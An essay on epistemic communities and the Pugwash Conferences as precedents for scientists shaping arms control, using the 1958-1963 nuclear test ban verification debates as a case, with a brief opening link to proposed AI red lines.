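# Epistemic communities and Pugwash as precedents for scientists shaping arms control

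## Epistemic communities, Pugwash and how a proposal becomes treaty text

Between 1963 and 1993, governments adopted treaties that limited nuclear tests and missile defences, banned biological and chemical weapons, and phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists had argued for limits in all of these fields before governments agreed to them. Other proposals from the same circles were never adopted, or entered a treaty only decades later. These cases raise the question of when an expert proposal becomes a binding rule. The same question now arises for AI red lines, which are capabilities, behaviours or uses of AI systems that proponents of the red lines want prohibited everywhere.

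Political scientists often explain how scientists shape arms control with the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Peter Haas gave the term its usual meaning in 1992. Much of the Cold War evidence concerns people who met through the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, private international meetings of scientists that began in 1957, but the network was distinct from the meetings. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think the conferences had more in common with an international non-governmental organisation than with an epistemic community. Emanuel Adler, whose 1992 study Kraft and Sachse (2020) discuss in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, called Pugwash a "switchboard" through which experts made and kept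 connections. That description fits the attendance lists well, because the organisers invited sceptics and government advisers as well as campaigners. Attendance is therefore weak evidence that a participant shared a policy aim with the others.

### How Pugwash began and how it worked

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, was much more powerful than its designers expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, the crew developed radiation sickness, and one man died. That December the philosopher and mathematician Bertrand Russell spoke on BBC radio about the danger of nuclear war, then reworked the broadcast into a statement for eminent scientists to sign. He released it in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death, and the text became known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Nine of its eleven signatories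 had won Nobel Prizes. Only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Eastern bloc. The signatories called for an end to the arms race and urged scientists to "assemble in conference" to appraise the danger from weapons of mass destruction.

The conference took two years to arrange. Russell insisted that it be visibly independent of existing organisations, several of which had Communist ties. Soviet scientists could take part only because controls had loosened after Stalin's death. In July 1957 twenty-two participants met in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Perry Robinson (1998), in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*, counts fifteen physicists, two chemists, a biophysicist, a biologist, two physicians and a lawyer. They came from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Japan, Canada, Australia, Austria and Poland.

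Cyrus Eaton, a steel magnate, lent his estate and paid the costs. The Pugwash Continuing Committee (1959) noted that he was born in the same village. His money soon became a problem because he was openly friendly towards the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In September 1960 newspapers quoted him on the next session of "his" conference. Sachse describes that report as the last straw for the American organisers, who feared the meetings would lose their reputation for political neutrality. By then an Austrian foundation had paid most of the costs of two conferences, and during the 1960s the host country's science academy usually paid.

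At the first meeting the participants agreed to try to influence governments, give scientists a channel of communication and educate the public. A Continuing Committee of three Britons, one American and one Soviet organised the meetings and chose the topics and guests. Pugwash had no formal membership. People officially attended as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, but Communist states selected and briefed their own delegates. Sessions were closed, and under the Chatham House rule nobody could disclose afterwards who had said what. The committee wanted participants to be able to try out ideas without having to defend them at home. Historians have thin records as a result, and Perry Robinson, who took part in the work on chemical and biological weapons for three decades, warns that any verdict on what it achieved must be tentative.

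National groups did the work between conferences. Ten existed by 1962 and more than thirty a decade later. Each followed nuclear developments in its own country, reported to the committee every year and contributed money. Study groups came later and grew out of a disagreement about what the conferences were for.

### Stowe and the turn to small groups

Educating the public and talking frankly in private are hard to do at the same meeting. Pugwash's early leaders gave a good deal of weight to the public side. At the third conference, in Austria in September 1958, participants adopted the Vienna Declaration, a seven-part statement on war, the arms race, the hazards of bomb tests and the responsibilities of scientists. They then addressed an audience of about 10,000 people in Vienna. A text that scientists from both blocs can sign tends to be general, and the physicist Leo Szilard had already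 complained about this in 1957, when he wanted a more focused communiqué. Pugwash (1957) announced the first conference's closing statement as "unanimously adopted" by the scientists listed beneath the announcement, who did not include Szilard.

The difficulty became apparent at Stowe, Vermont, where two conferences met back to back in September 1961, just after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. The second, on disarmament and world security, drew people much closer to government than the founders had been. *The Seventh International Conference on Science and World Affairs* (1961) lists William Penney of the UK Atomic Energy Authority and, as observers, Solly Zuckerman of the British Ministry of Defence and Amrom Katz of the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. On the fifth day Szilard circulated a draft closing statement, in which he wrote that 43 scientists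 from 11 countries had examined why relations had deteriorated to the point where bomb tests resumed, and had reached no consensus. He added that opinions on disarmament by stages often did not divide along national lines.

Several Americans declined to endorse the conference's final statement. Perry Robinson names Katz, Robert Bowie, Donald Brennan and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard academic, and notes that the leading British participants were not among the dissenters. Back at Harvard, Kissinger told The Harvard Crimson (1961) that the United States could lose the arms race if it was careless about disarmament. He would not discuss the conference, citing the scientists' rule of secrecy.

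Perry Robinson suggests that Stowe may have been a turning point, after which Pugwash retreated from public declarations because some participants found them too close to Cold War rhetoric. But the change seems to have started earlier. In March 1961 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had formed a committee on arms control, which led to a long series of private talks between American and Soviet scientists. State Department papers from 1960 and 1961 show officials losing patience with propaganda at the large meetings; one of them, Walt Rostow, wanted "serious discussions between technicians". In Congress, Senator Thomas Dodd published a staff report in May 1961 that treated the conferences as an instrument of Soviet propaganda, although Rubinson (2020), in *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"*, finds that it did the American group little immediate harm. Stowe seems to have confirmed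 a preference for private discussion that many of the Americans already held.

The practical changes were modest but lasting. Working groups became a routine part of each conference from 1961. After the 1963 meeting in Dubrovnik, the press statement printed in the Pugwash newsletter (Pugwash 1963) came from the Continuing Committee, so the other participants did not have to sign or refuse it. In 1964, at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, the committee set up study groups that could stay with one subject for years. Perry Robinson counts two, on European security and on biological warfare; Kraft and colleagues list two further topics, East-West integration and UNESCO. Perry Robinson speculates that the leadership had accepted that declarations by eminent scientists were not enough, and that governments would listen to scientists mainly on subjects they had studied thoroughly. If so, the change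 brought Pugwash nearer to treaty-making, because diplomats can use a detailed inspection scheme in a negotiation but can do little with an appeal to end war.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats now call meetings of this kind Track II dialogue: unofficial talks between people from rival states who do not speak for their governments. In official talks, or Track I, delegates carry instructions and can commit their states. For that reason they seldom think aloud, because the other side may treat a passing remark as an offer. Participants in Track II can explore a concession that neither government has approved, and both governments can disown it the next day. They cannot agree to anything. Whatever they work out has no effect until somebody persuades an official to adopt it. (When serving officials join in unofficially, practitioners speak of Track 1.5.)

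That last step often failed. The main route for American participants was the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists at the White House, and Rubinson describes their influence there in the late 1950s as intermittent. In March 1960 the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, the chief American organiser, tried to interest Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, in the conferences. Kistiakowsky replied that he was not at all sure of their value. By September 1961 he had left the post and was listed as a participant at Stowe. By 1967 the physicist Joseph Rotblat, Pugwash's secretary general, was describing Pugwash as an unofficial channel for airing ideas before governments took them up.

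### Five stages from proposal to treaty

Saying that a proposal was "taken up" can mean anything from a friendly hearing in one ministry to a binding treaty article. Five stages help distinguish these outcomes: expert proposal, government position, negotiating mandate, draft text and adopted text. To illustrate the stages, suppose a group of chemists proposes that *no state shall store more than ten tonnes of compound K at any one site*. Compound K is an imaginary industrial chemical that an army could turn into a weapon.

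At the *expert proposal* stage, the chemists decide. They have to agree that K is dangerous, that ten tonnes is a sensible limit and that a limit on storage would help. The idea can fail here because the evidence is poor, the experts disagree or none of them knows anyone in government.

The proposal becomes a *government position* when at least one state adopts it as policy. A president, a prime minister or a ruling committee decides, usually after ministries have argued over it. The foreign ministry may like the rule while the defence ministry wants to keep its stocks and the trade ministry has heard from manufacturers. A change of leader can revive or end a proposal at this point, regardless of the chemical evidence.

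A *negotiating mandate* exists when states have agreed to negotiate over the subject and have given their delegations instructions. In a forum that works by consensus, a single state can keep K off the agenda, or allow it on but narrow the terms. If the mandate covers only military stocks, for example, civilian warehouses are excluded from the treaty before drafting begins.

Negotiators, lawyers and technical advisers then produce a draft text, and details that the chemists thought minor become the main dispute, such as whether two depots behind one fence are a single site or whether a loaded railway wagon counts as storage. A figure of ten tonnes may rise to fifty because one delegation's largest plant holds forty-five. Drafters commonly put contested words in square brackets, and negotiators may drop a clause that is still in brackets when time runs out.

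Verification, or checking whether other parties are keeping a treaty, often causes the most trouble in drafting. States can use national technical means, their own remote monitoring systems such as satellites and seismometers, without needing permission to enter another country. A satellite could count the storage tanks at a chemical plant, but it could not tell whether they held K or cooking oil. The parties would need on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place where a breach is suspected or must be ruled out. Inspectors could take a sample, but they might also see production secrets or an unrelated military project, and a state can refuse them on those grounds, sincerely or as a pretext. The negotiators may then have to choose between a limit that nobody can check and no limit at all. Perry Robinson uses the term "outline" regime for an arrangement that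 has a norm and rules but no agreed procedures for carrying them out.

The *adopted text* is the wording that the negotiating states approve, by consensus or by vote. A government can still refuse to approve it after years of talks. Approval alone does not bind any state. States have to ratify the treaty or join it by an equivalent step, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The treaty takes effect only after meeting the conditions it sets, often a minimum number of ratifications. By then, the chemists might find that the treaty limits compound K to fifty tonnes, covers only military depots, and provides for no inspectors.

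## How experts are supposed to influence states, and what critics dispute

The chemists in the compound K example might be a profession, a pressure group or an epistemic community, depending on what they have in common. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, sets out what members of an epistemic community need besides recognised expertise. They must have an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy, and although they may come from several disciplines, they share four things:

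- Principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act. The chemists think that no army should have K as a weapon.
- Causal beliefs about what produces the problem and how a policy would change it. The chemists think an army could quickly convert a large store of K, so smaller stores would reduce the danger.
- Notions of validity, or internal standards for weighing evidence. The chemists trust the same laboratory tests and would drop a claim that failed them.
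- A common policy enterprise, meaning work on a set of problems in the belief that it will improve human welfare. The chemists all want a limit on storage.

For Haas, members of an epistemic community can be economists or engineers as well as natural scientists, if society values what they know. Members do not have to live in different countries or hold formal meetings.

Members of an interest group can want the same thing for different reasons. Manufacturers of K may all oppose the limit, one because of the cost and another because it thinks the danger is imaginary. Haas places social movements in the same category because their supporters share principles but may disagree about causes. Members of a profession tend to share a body of knowledge but not political commitments. Economists as a whole are a profession, for example, but the Keynesians among them could form an epistemic community.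 In M. J. Peterson's study of whaling, in the same journal issue, whale scientists were the epistemic community, industry managers were an interest group, and environmentalists were a lobbying coalition.

Haas also proposes a test of behaviour. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Historians will rarely be able to apply this test, because scientists seldom abandon a theory halfway through a negotiation. A more practical test is to compare what experts wrote before they became involved in policy with what they later advised. Haas suggests reading their early publications, speeches and testimony, and checking whether their mathematical models use the same variables and equations. He also suggests looking for names that recur on delegation lists.

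### From uncertainty to a post in government

Haas's explanation starts with officials who do not know what their own state should want. Success depends on what other states do, and any action has several consequences that the officials can only partly estimate. They may be able to list the possible outcomes but not say how likely each one is. Haas means uncertainty about physical or social processes, such as how a chemical behaves in the upper atmosphere, rather than about a rival's intentions, which diplomats and intelligence officers routinely guess at.

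Officials can tolerate this kind of ignorance for years, so they often look for help only after a crisis. The Castle Bravo fallout is the kind of crisis Haas means. A crisis also disrupts ordinary politics, because leaders can no longer tell who their allies will be or which policy will keep them in power. The explanation fails at this step if officials are confident they already understand the problem, or if existing procedures can handle the shock.

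The officials then have to turn to outside experts, and Haas leaves open why they would. Some contributors to the 1992 issue drew on organisation theory and assumed that officials defer to anyone with credible technical advice. Others drew on political research and assumed that leaders defer only to advice that serves their existing aims. Officials may also have their own specialists, or may ask for statistics and use them to justify waiting. Haas concedes that political considerations tend to decide the issue if the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions.

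Experts who get a hearing can explain what causes a problem, who would gain or lose from a policy, and what else the policy would affect. Officials may work out their state's interests from that explanation. Adler and Haas (2009), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, a Spanish translation of their conclusion to the 1992 issue, cite international services as an example. A network of experts influenced the result before anyone negotiated the details, by persuading governments to think of services as "trade". The subject therefore went to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose members were committed to opening markets. Adler and Haas think the outcome would have been regulation if the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development had taken it up.

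Framing has less effect when leaders hold firm views or when rival experts describe the issue differently. It can also succeed without producing an agreement. In talks on international commodity arrangements, new knowledge led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and attempts to coordinate policy collapsed. Haas argues that expert influence leads to cooperation only when the experts' own causal beliefs imply a need for it.

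In the last step, members of the community gain posts in ministries, regulatory agencies, advisory bodies and international secretariats. There they can keep advising after the crisis has faded and write their assumptions into routine decisions. But a post may bring little influence if a more powerful department disagrees or a new leader brings in different people. Adler and Haas answer that habit and institutional inertia can keep ideas in place after the people who brought them have left. They point out that states kept to the GATT's free-trade principles while domestic pressure for protection was growing.

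All of this could happen within one government without producing a treaty. Haas expects officials in one state to influence those in others, but he accepts that the international distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow the experts' preferences. He therefore presents the theory as a supplement to explanations based on power.

### Adler's evolutionary version

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) gives governments a more active role and argues that a community within a single country can start the process. In the case of missile defence, American experts developed ideas about arms control, their government selected some as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. These experts belonged to several factions with enough common ground to oppose the same rivals.

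Adler and Haas turned this into a general model of how policy evolves, with four steps:

- In *innovation*, experts define the problem, the interests at stake and possible standards.
- In *selection*, a political process makes some of those ideas into national policy.
- In *diffusion*, ideas spread to other governments and to international organisations.
- In *persistence*, institutions keep using them.

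Adler and Haas list diffusion before selection, but in Adler's own case the American government chose the ideas before they reached Soviet policy. The order matters in arms control because, if selection comes first, a rival government hears the proposal from a state that can offer something in return, as well as from visiting scientists. Adler and Haas accordingly expect that the more influence a community gains at home, the more likely its state is to use its power to promote the community's ideas.

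The steps correspond only loosely to the five stages from expert proposal to adopted text. Innovation resembles the expert proposal, and selection produces a government position. Diffusion can help produce a negotiating mandate and a draft, but it can also happen in private conversations years before either exists. Persistence mostly concerns what happens after states adopt a text.

Adler and Haas stress that evolution is a metaphor here, since a rejected idea, unlike an extinct species, can return when someone reinterprets it for new circumstances. They borrow more from developmental biology, in which an early change limits what can come later. Birds, for example, cannot go back to an earlier form once they have skeletons suited to flight. An early choice of institution or definition could similarly restrict later negotiators.

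The claim that rejected ideas can be shelved and adopted later suits arms control, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can describe any failure as an idea that has not been adopted yet. They can avoid this by stating in advance what would have to change for the idea to return. For example, if officials rejected an inspection scheme because it exposed military secrets, defenders should predict that a later government with the same fear would reject it too.

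### Do governments choose the experts they like?

A president who wants a treaty can appoint scientists who favour one, then present their advice as a reason for signing it. Haas acknowledges that leaders sometimes consult experts to legitimise a policy and may blame them if it goes badly, but he argues that experts brought in for political reasons can still move policy towards goals the leaders did not have at first. Leaders who delegate authority to experts in a crisis may also leave it with them afterwards. The objection is less of a problem for Adler's model, which includes political selection as a step. But Adler must then explain why a government selected one idea over another, and the answer may lie in the government's existing aims.

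Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, reviews several versions of this criticism. David Toke and Ronald Krebs argued that scholars assume too readily that experts can reach decision-makers. Toke added that governments may know more than outside experts about how to handle a crisis. Krebs thought that experts might dominate on technical matters, such as the effects of pollution, but that leaders rarely rely on them to understand the basic issues of international politics. Cross replies that many epistemic communities exist inside government, where access is not a problem. She also notes that governments sometimes assemble groups of experts, which may later develop their own aims.

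Her reply deals with access better than with selection. A government that assembles a committee can choose people who already agree with it. To show that the committee made a difference, a historian would need evidence that officials held another view beforehand, or that the members gave advice their sponsors had not wanted. Knowing which experts the government passed over would also help.

### Can knowledge be separated from politics?

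Karen Litfin, a political scientist, challenged the idea that experts give governments finished knowledge. In her 1994 book on the ozone negotiations, she argued that the people who translate science for officials choose how to frame it. The same findings can support different policies, and political circumstances affect which framing officials accept. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology in public life, has argued more broadly that scientific knowledge and political order shape each other. In comparing countries, she found that their institutions differ in what they treat as sound evidence.

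Haas had already recognised part of the difficulty, noting that governments often react differently to the same evidence. He cited research on the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, whose cancer risks American and British authorities assessed differently. He thought this left it unclear how much agreed knowledge could explain on its own.

He also accepted that social conditions influence what experts believe. His theory concerns whether experts affect policy and does not require them to be right. He rejected the stronger claim that all expert advice merely disguises deeper economic interests. He argued that experts do not all face the same pressures, and that experts in a field can detect and reduce its distortions over time. He mentioned atmospheric scientists in industry who stood by their findings on ozone even though these ran against their company's immediate interests.

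That example is good evidence that experts can be independent of their employers, but it does not rebut Litfin's argument. Scientists may report their results honestly while officials and intermediaries decide which results matter. The best test of her argument is to compare how two governments interpret the same evidence. If both accept it but draw different conclusions, domestic politics accounts for much of what Haas attributes to knowledge.

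### Could bargaining explain the same outcome?

James Sebenius, a specialist in negotiation, wrote *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* as a commentary for the 1992 issue. Sebenius (1992) objects that scholars usually treat cooperation as something states either do or do not do. This omits how states divide the benefits and whether a different agreement could have made all of them better off.

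Suppose, for example, that State A has a plant holding 45 tonnes of Compound K and will refuse any lower limit, while State B thinks a limit above 60 tonnes would be worthless. They can agree on any figure from 45 to 60. The chemists then persuade A that it could run the plant safely with only 20 tonnes in store, which widens the range to between 20 and 60. If the treaty sets the limit at 50, the chemists have made no visible difference, because A and B could have agreed on 50 without them. A limit of 30 would be much better evidence of their influence, since A would previously have refused it. Even then, the chemists would only have made 30 possible, and the states' bargaining strength would explain why they settled on 30 rather than 40.

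Adler and Haas reply that they want to explain the origins of each side's options and preferences, which theories of rational bargaining take as given. In the example, this means explaining why A lowered its minimum from 45 tonnes to 20. They describe a similar division in the 1944 Bretton Woods agreement on the international monetary system. Experts had reached a consensus on fixed exchange rates and on currencies convertible into dollars backed by gold, but political strength determined how much responsibility debtor and creditor countries would bear.

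The two approaches are therefore compatible up to a point, and most treaties probably need both. The remaining dispute is over how experts get their way. According to Cross, Sebenius and Claire Dunlop think that experts have to join political coalitions and so end up bargaining like everyone else. If they are right, a scientist's authority is one source of bargaining power among others, and a state with enough at stake can overcome it.

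### The shortage of failures

Researchers who start from a successful treaty and work backwards will usually find some experts who supported it, but they may overlook an equally able group whose proposal failed. Cross complains that most of the research consists of single case studies, many of them about environmental scientists and economists. Anthony Zito, a sceptic who studied European policy on acid rain, chose a case in which expert influence should have been easy to find. That was a reasonable way to look for the limits of their influence, but success under favourable conditions is weak evidence about harder cases.

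Some research has examined failures, such as the commodity talks. John Ikenberry's study of the post-war economic settlement examined how politics can block an expert consensus. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* covers promising programmes of American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, many of which faltered. Others had blamed high-level politics and changing national interests for the failures, and the study concentrates on how scientists and strategists helped the cooperation to begin. This helps explain innovation, but a group that can start a programme may not be able to protect it. Pugwash allows a better comparison of outcomes, because people in the same network made proposals that succeeded, failed or waited for decades.

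### Cross's revision: how closely experts hold together

Cross suggests that scholars should stop asking only whether an epistemic community exists and ask how strong it is. Her main hypothesis is that a more cohesive community is more likely to influence policy, because officials find experts more persuasive when they speak with one voice. She proposes four measures of cohesion:

- how competitive selection is and how rigorously members train;
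- how often they meet, and in what kind of setting;
- whether they share professional norms, including ways of reaching consensus;
- whether they have a common culture, with a sense of shared purpose and identity.

A community can be weak on one measure and strong on others. Cross expects informal meetings in small groups to be especially useful. She also includes diplomats, judges and military officers in epistemic communities, though they may never publish a scientific paper. Her example is a group of senior military officials in the European Union. When their capitals give them rigid instructions that conflict with an existing consensus, they often stay away from the meeting and send their deputies to read the instructions out.

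Pugwash would rate as only partly cohesive. Its study groups met repeatedly in private, which should have helped members develop common norms. But the participants had trained in different countries and professions, and Communist governments chose their own delegates. Cross's hypothesis implies that the study groups should have had more influence than the large conferences. Adler's account of missile defence suggests that less cohesion is needed, since factions with limited common ground were enough in that case. Researchers can compare the theories on this point if they measure cohesion before the outcome, because success may itself bring a group closer together, and members who disagreed at the time may later remember a consensus.

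Cross also argues that uncertainty is normal in international politics and that experts work on policy between crises as well as after them. For example, the first international sanitary guidelines became possible when scientists agreed on the cause of cholera in the late 1890s. Her correction is useful for long negotiations, but if uncertainty is present almost everywhere, it cannot explain why experts succeed in one case and fail in another. Access, timing and cohesion then have to explain more of the difference.

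### Conditions that the cases can test

Cross draws on an earlier summary by Zito to collect conditions that several scholars had proposed for expert influence. Much of the research behind them concerned European or domestic policy, so it is uncertain whether they hold between military rivals. The table below lists the main conditions and Cross's own hypothesis, each with a result that would count against it.

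| Experts are more likely to influence a treaty when | Evidence against the condition |
|---|---|
| A crisis or failed policy has left officials unsure what to do | Officials were confident in their policy and changed it on expert advice anyway |
| The experts agree with one another, and competing groups are less united | Governments adopted a proposal that divided the experts, or ignored a united group |
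| Members hold government posts or can reach the people who decide | Outsiders succeeded where well-placed experts with a similar proposal failed |
| They become involved before governments have settled the terms of debate | Experts changed an important provision after positions had hardened |
| They have respected quantitative data, especially about a natural system | Good measurements were available, but governments disregarded them |
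| The proposal fits the aims and norms of existing institutions | A government gave up an established aim because of the advice |
| The experts form a cohesive group | A loose network did as well as a close one in similar circumstances |

A single case can rarely settle any of these, because the conditions tend to occur together. Scientists with good data, for example, are also more likely to agree with one another and to receive government appointments. Haas recommends comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing policy before, during and after its involvement. The first comparison is difficult in Cold War arms control because the United States and the Soviet Union both had scientists in the discussions. It is often easier to compare two proposals that the same scientists made to the same governments, only one of which became treaty text.

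## Making a ban checkable in the nuclear test ban talks

Between 1958 and 1963 the American, Soviet and British governments discussed two bans on nuclear tests. One would cover tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the other would also cover tests underground. Many of the same scientists advised the governments on both, so the two bans can be compared. States adopted the narrower ban in 1963 and the wider one only in 1996, partly because an underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake at a distance.

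Public campaigns against testing were mostly about fallout. After Castle Bravo, many physicians and biologists warned that atmospheric tests would spread radioactive material around the world and cause genetic damage. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more deaths from cancer. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted the development of nuclear weapons, replied that cigarettes shortened lives far more than fallout did. In January 1958 Pauling sent the United Nations a petition signed by 9,235 scientists in 44 countries, and the Soviet government cited it that year when calling for an end to testing.

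American weapons designers had meanwhile found a way to test without fallout. In September 1957 they set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT), under the Nevada desert, and the rock contained all the radioactive products. Underground testing weakened the main public objection to testing, but it also removed most of the evidence that foreign observers relied on. Explosions in the air produce sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and explosions in the sea send sound a long way through the water. A distant observer can detect a deep underground explosion only by its seismic waves.

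Detecting those waves is easier than identifying their source. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* told the US National Security Council that the existing American system would almost certainly detect a 10-kiloton underground explosion but could not identify it as nuclear. In 1958 scientists accepted only one method for telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave should move the ground upwards at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the first wave should move the ground downwards at some stations.

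The test works only if several stations record that first movement clearly, and background noise can hide it when the explosion is small. A ban on smaller explosions therefore needs more stations. The network must also distinguish those explosions from more earthquakes, since weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. American researchers estimated in 1962 that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 170 above magnitude 4.0. If the network could not identify one of them, inspectors might have to visit the site.

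### The 1958 Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower proposed technical talks on these problems in April 1958. Khrushchev at first objected that a test ban was a political question, then agreed in May. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviet side regarded the talks as a formality before a treaty, while the Americans wanted to know whether a treaty was feasible.

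The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August. Unlike Pugwash, it was official, with delegations from the United States, Britain, France, Canada, the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. The American team consisted of an opponent of a test ban, Ernest Lawrence, a moderate supporter, Robert Bacher, and a neutral chairman, James Fisk. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, quoted in Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, did not expect the scientists to need political guidance. The Soviet government sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, along with its chief scientist, the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov.

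Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations could handle underground tests. Western delegates would not rely on stations run by the country under suspicion, because a technician could make an upward movement look like a downward one by swapping a few wires. Two American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take a network of about 650 stations, if a clear first movement had to be recorded at five of them. Fedorov indicated that the Soviet Union would not accept such a network.

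William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of ten ships and 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers. He expected this network to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, but only a few of those near one kiloton. Raising the threshold from one kiloton to five cut the number of posts by about three-quarters. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 events a year of at least five kilotons would still need inspection. A team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*

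The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan. The experts did not settle who could order an inspection. The Western side wanted every suspicious event that the network failed to identify inspected, while the Soviet side wanted each inspection decided case by case, subject to a veto. Eisenhower still responded to the report the day after the conference closed, proposing formal negotiations and offering to stop testing for a year once they began. Few expert proposals have led to a negotiating mandate so quickly, although both governments had already decided to explore a ban.

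### New data and the "big hole"

The agreement rested on seismic records of one underground explosion, Rainier. In October 1958, just before the diplomats met, the United States set off several more in the Hardtack II series. The new records suggested that underground explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed. In January 1959 American negotiators told Tsarapkin that Penney's network would reach its 90% standard at about 20 kilotons instead of five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion.

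At Teller's suggestion, Albert Latter and other physicists at RAND then studied how a state might cheat. They showed that if it set off a bomb in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of crushing, and far less energy would escape as seismic waves. They calculated that this method, known as decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. An explosion of 300 kilotons, twenty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, could then be mistaken for one of a single kiloton.

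Scientists from the three countries met again in Geneva at the end of 1959 and argued over how magnitude, *M*, depends on yield, *Y*, in kilotons. Barth gives the two formulas:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The formulas give similar magnitudes at 20 kilotons, about 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Because of this gap, the Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide would exceed the signal from a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000. The Soviet scientists had left out readings from stations between roughly 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves. They also rejected the American seismograph because it differed from the model specified in 1958.

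Every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. In Haas's terms, the two delegations lacked shared standards of validity, so they did not form a single epistemic community on this question. Hans Bethe, an American physicist, strongly supported a ban but helped present the decoupling theory because he thought it was correct. Barth finds no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

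Later measurements showed that the American estimates were much too pessimistic. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion; Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero. Decoupling also proved difficult. American engineers planned a cavity for a test explosion of only 100 tons, and by 1965 they had spent more than $3.2 million without starting to build it.

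But some of the doubts were reasonable at the time. In December 1961 American scientists exploded a three-kiloton device 350 metres down in New Mexico salt. Seismologists calculated its depth as about 130 kilometres, so it would have been classed as an earthquake. Their calculated location was also so far off that inspectors limited to the search area in a Soviet proposal would have missed the site.

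### Black boxes

By 1962 the two sides were further apart on inspection than a year earlier. The Soviet Union had resumed testing and now argued that national technical means were enough to check any ban. At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London that September, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a possible compromise using sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed black boxes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) explained in March 1963 that unmanned stations in the main earthquake zones would record continuously, under some international arrangement for handling the equipment and collecting the data. The host country would not have to accept resident foreign staff, and the other side would get records from close to the source.

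In 1959 a US government panel had already suggested placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones to supplement staffed control posts (State Department, *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*). The London proposal was new mainly because Soviet scientists had put their names to it.

Officials noticed the idea within weeks. In *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, a transcript published by University of Virginia Press, President Kennedy and his advisers discuss a Soviet offer to suspend underground tests. Kennedy saw little advantage in a moratorium that nobody could police, and one adviser asked whether the offer might include "those automatic stations". The meeting took place more than two weeks before the Cuban missile crisis, so the crisis cannot have first brought the idea to Washington.

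Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told Parliament on 22 November 1962 that the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified events. However, he thought it would take a very large number of them to make a difference, and crews would have to service and replace them. He also said someone might interfere with the instruments, which he called "spoofing". His government still wanted on-site inspection.

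On 19 December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. He described the black boxes as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy rejected that description in his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). He had heard that it was a Soviet proposal. He wrote that the Americans who signed it had not represented the government or consulted responsible officials, and that none was a seismologist.

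This was a known hazard of unofficial talks. Khrushchev's government briefed its own Pugwash delegates, and he may have assumed that the Americans also had official backing. Kennedy also objected that the three sites lay outside the most active earthquake zones, so the stations would help to detect events but would do little to identify them as earthquakes. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the three.

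### Three inspections or seven

The number of inspections was harder to settle. The table shows what each side would accept on Soviet territory each year.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Every suspicious unidentified event | Case by case, with a veto |
| Early 1960 | About 20 | No quota |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the earlier 12 to 20 | None |
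| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

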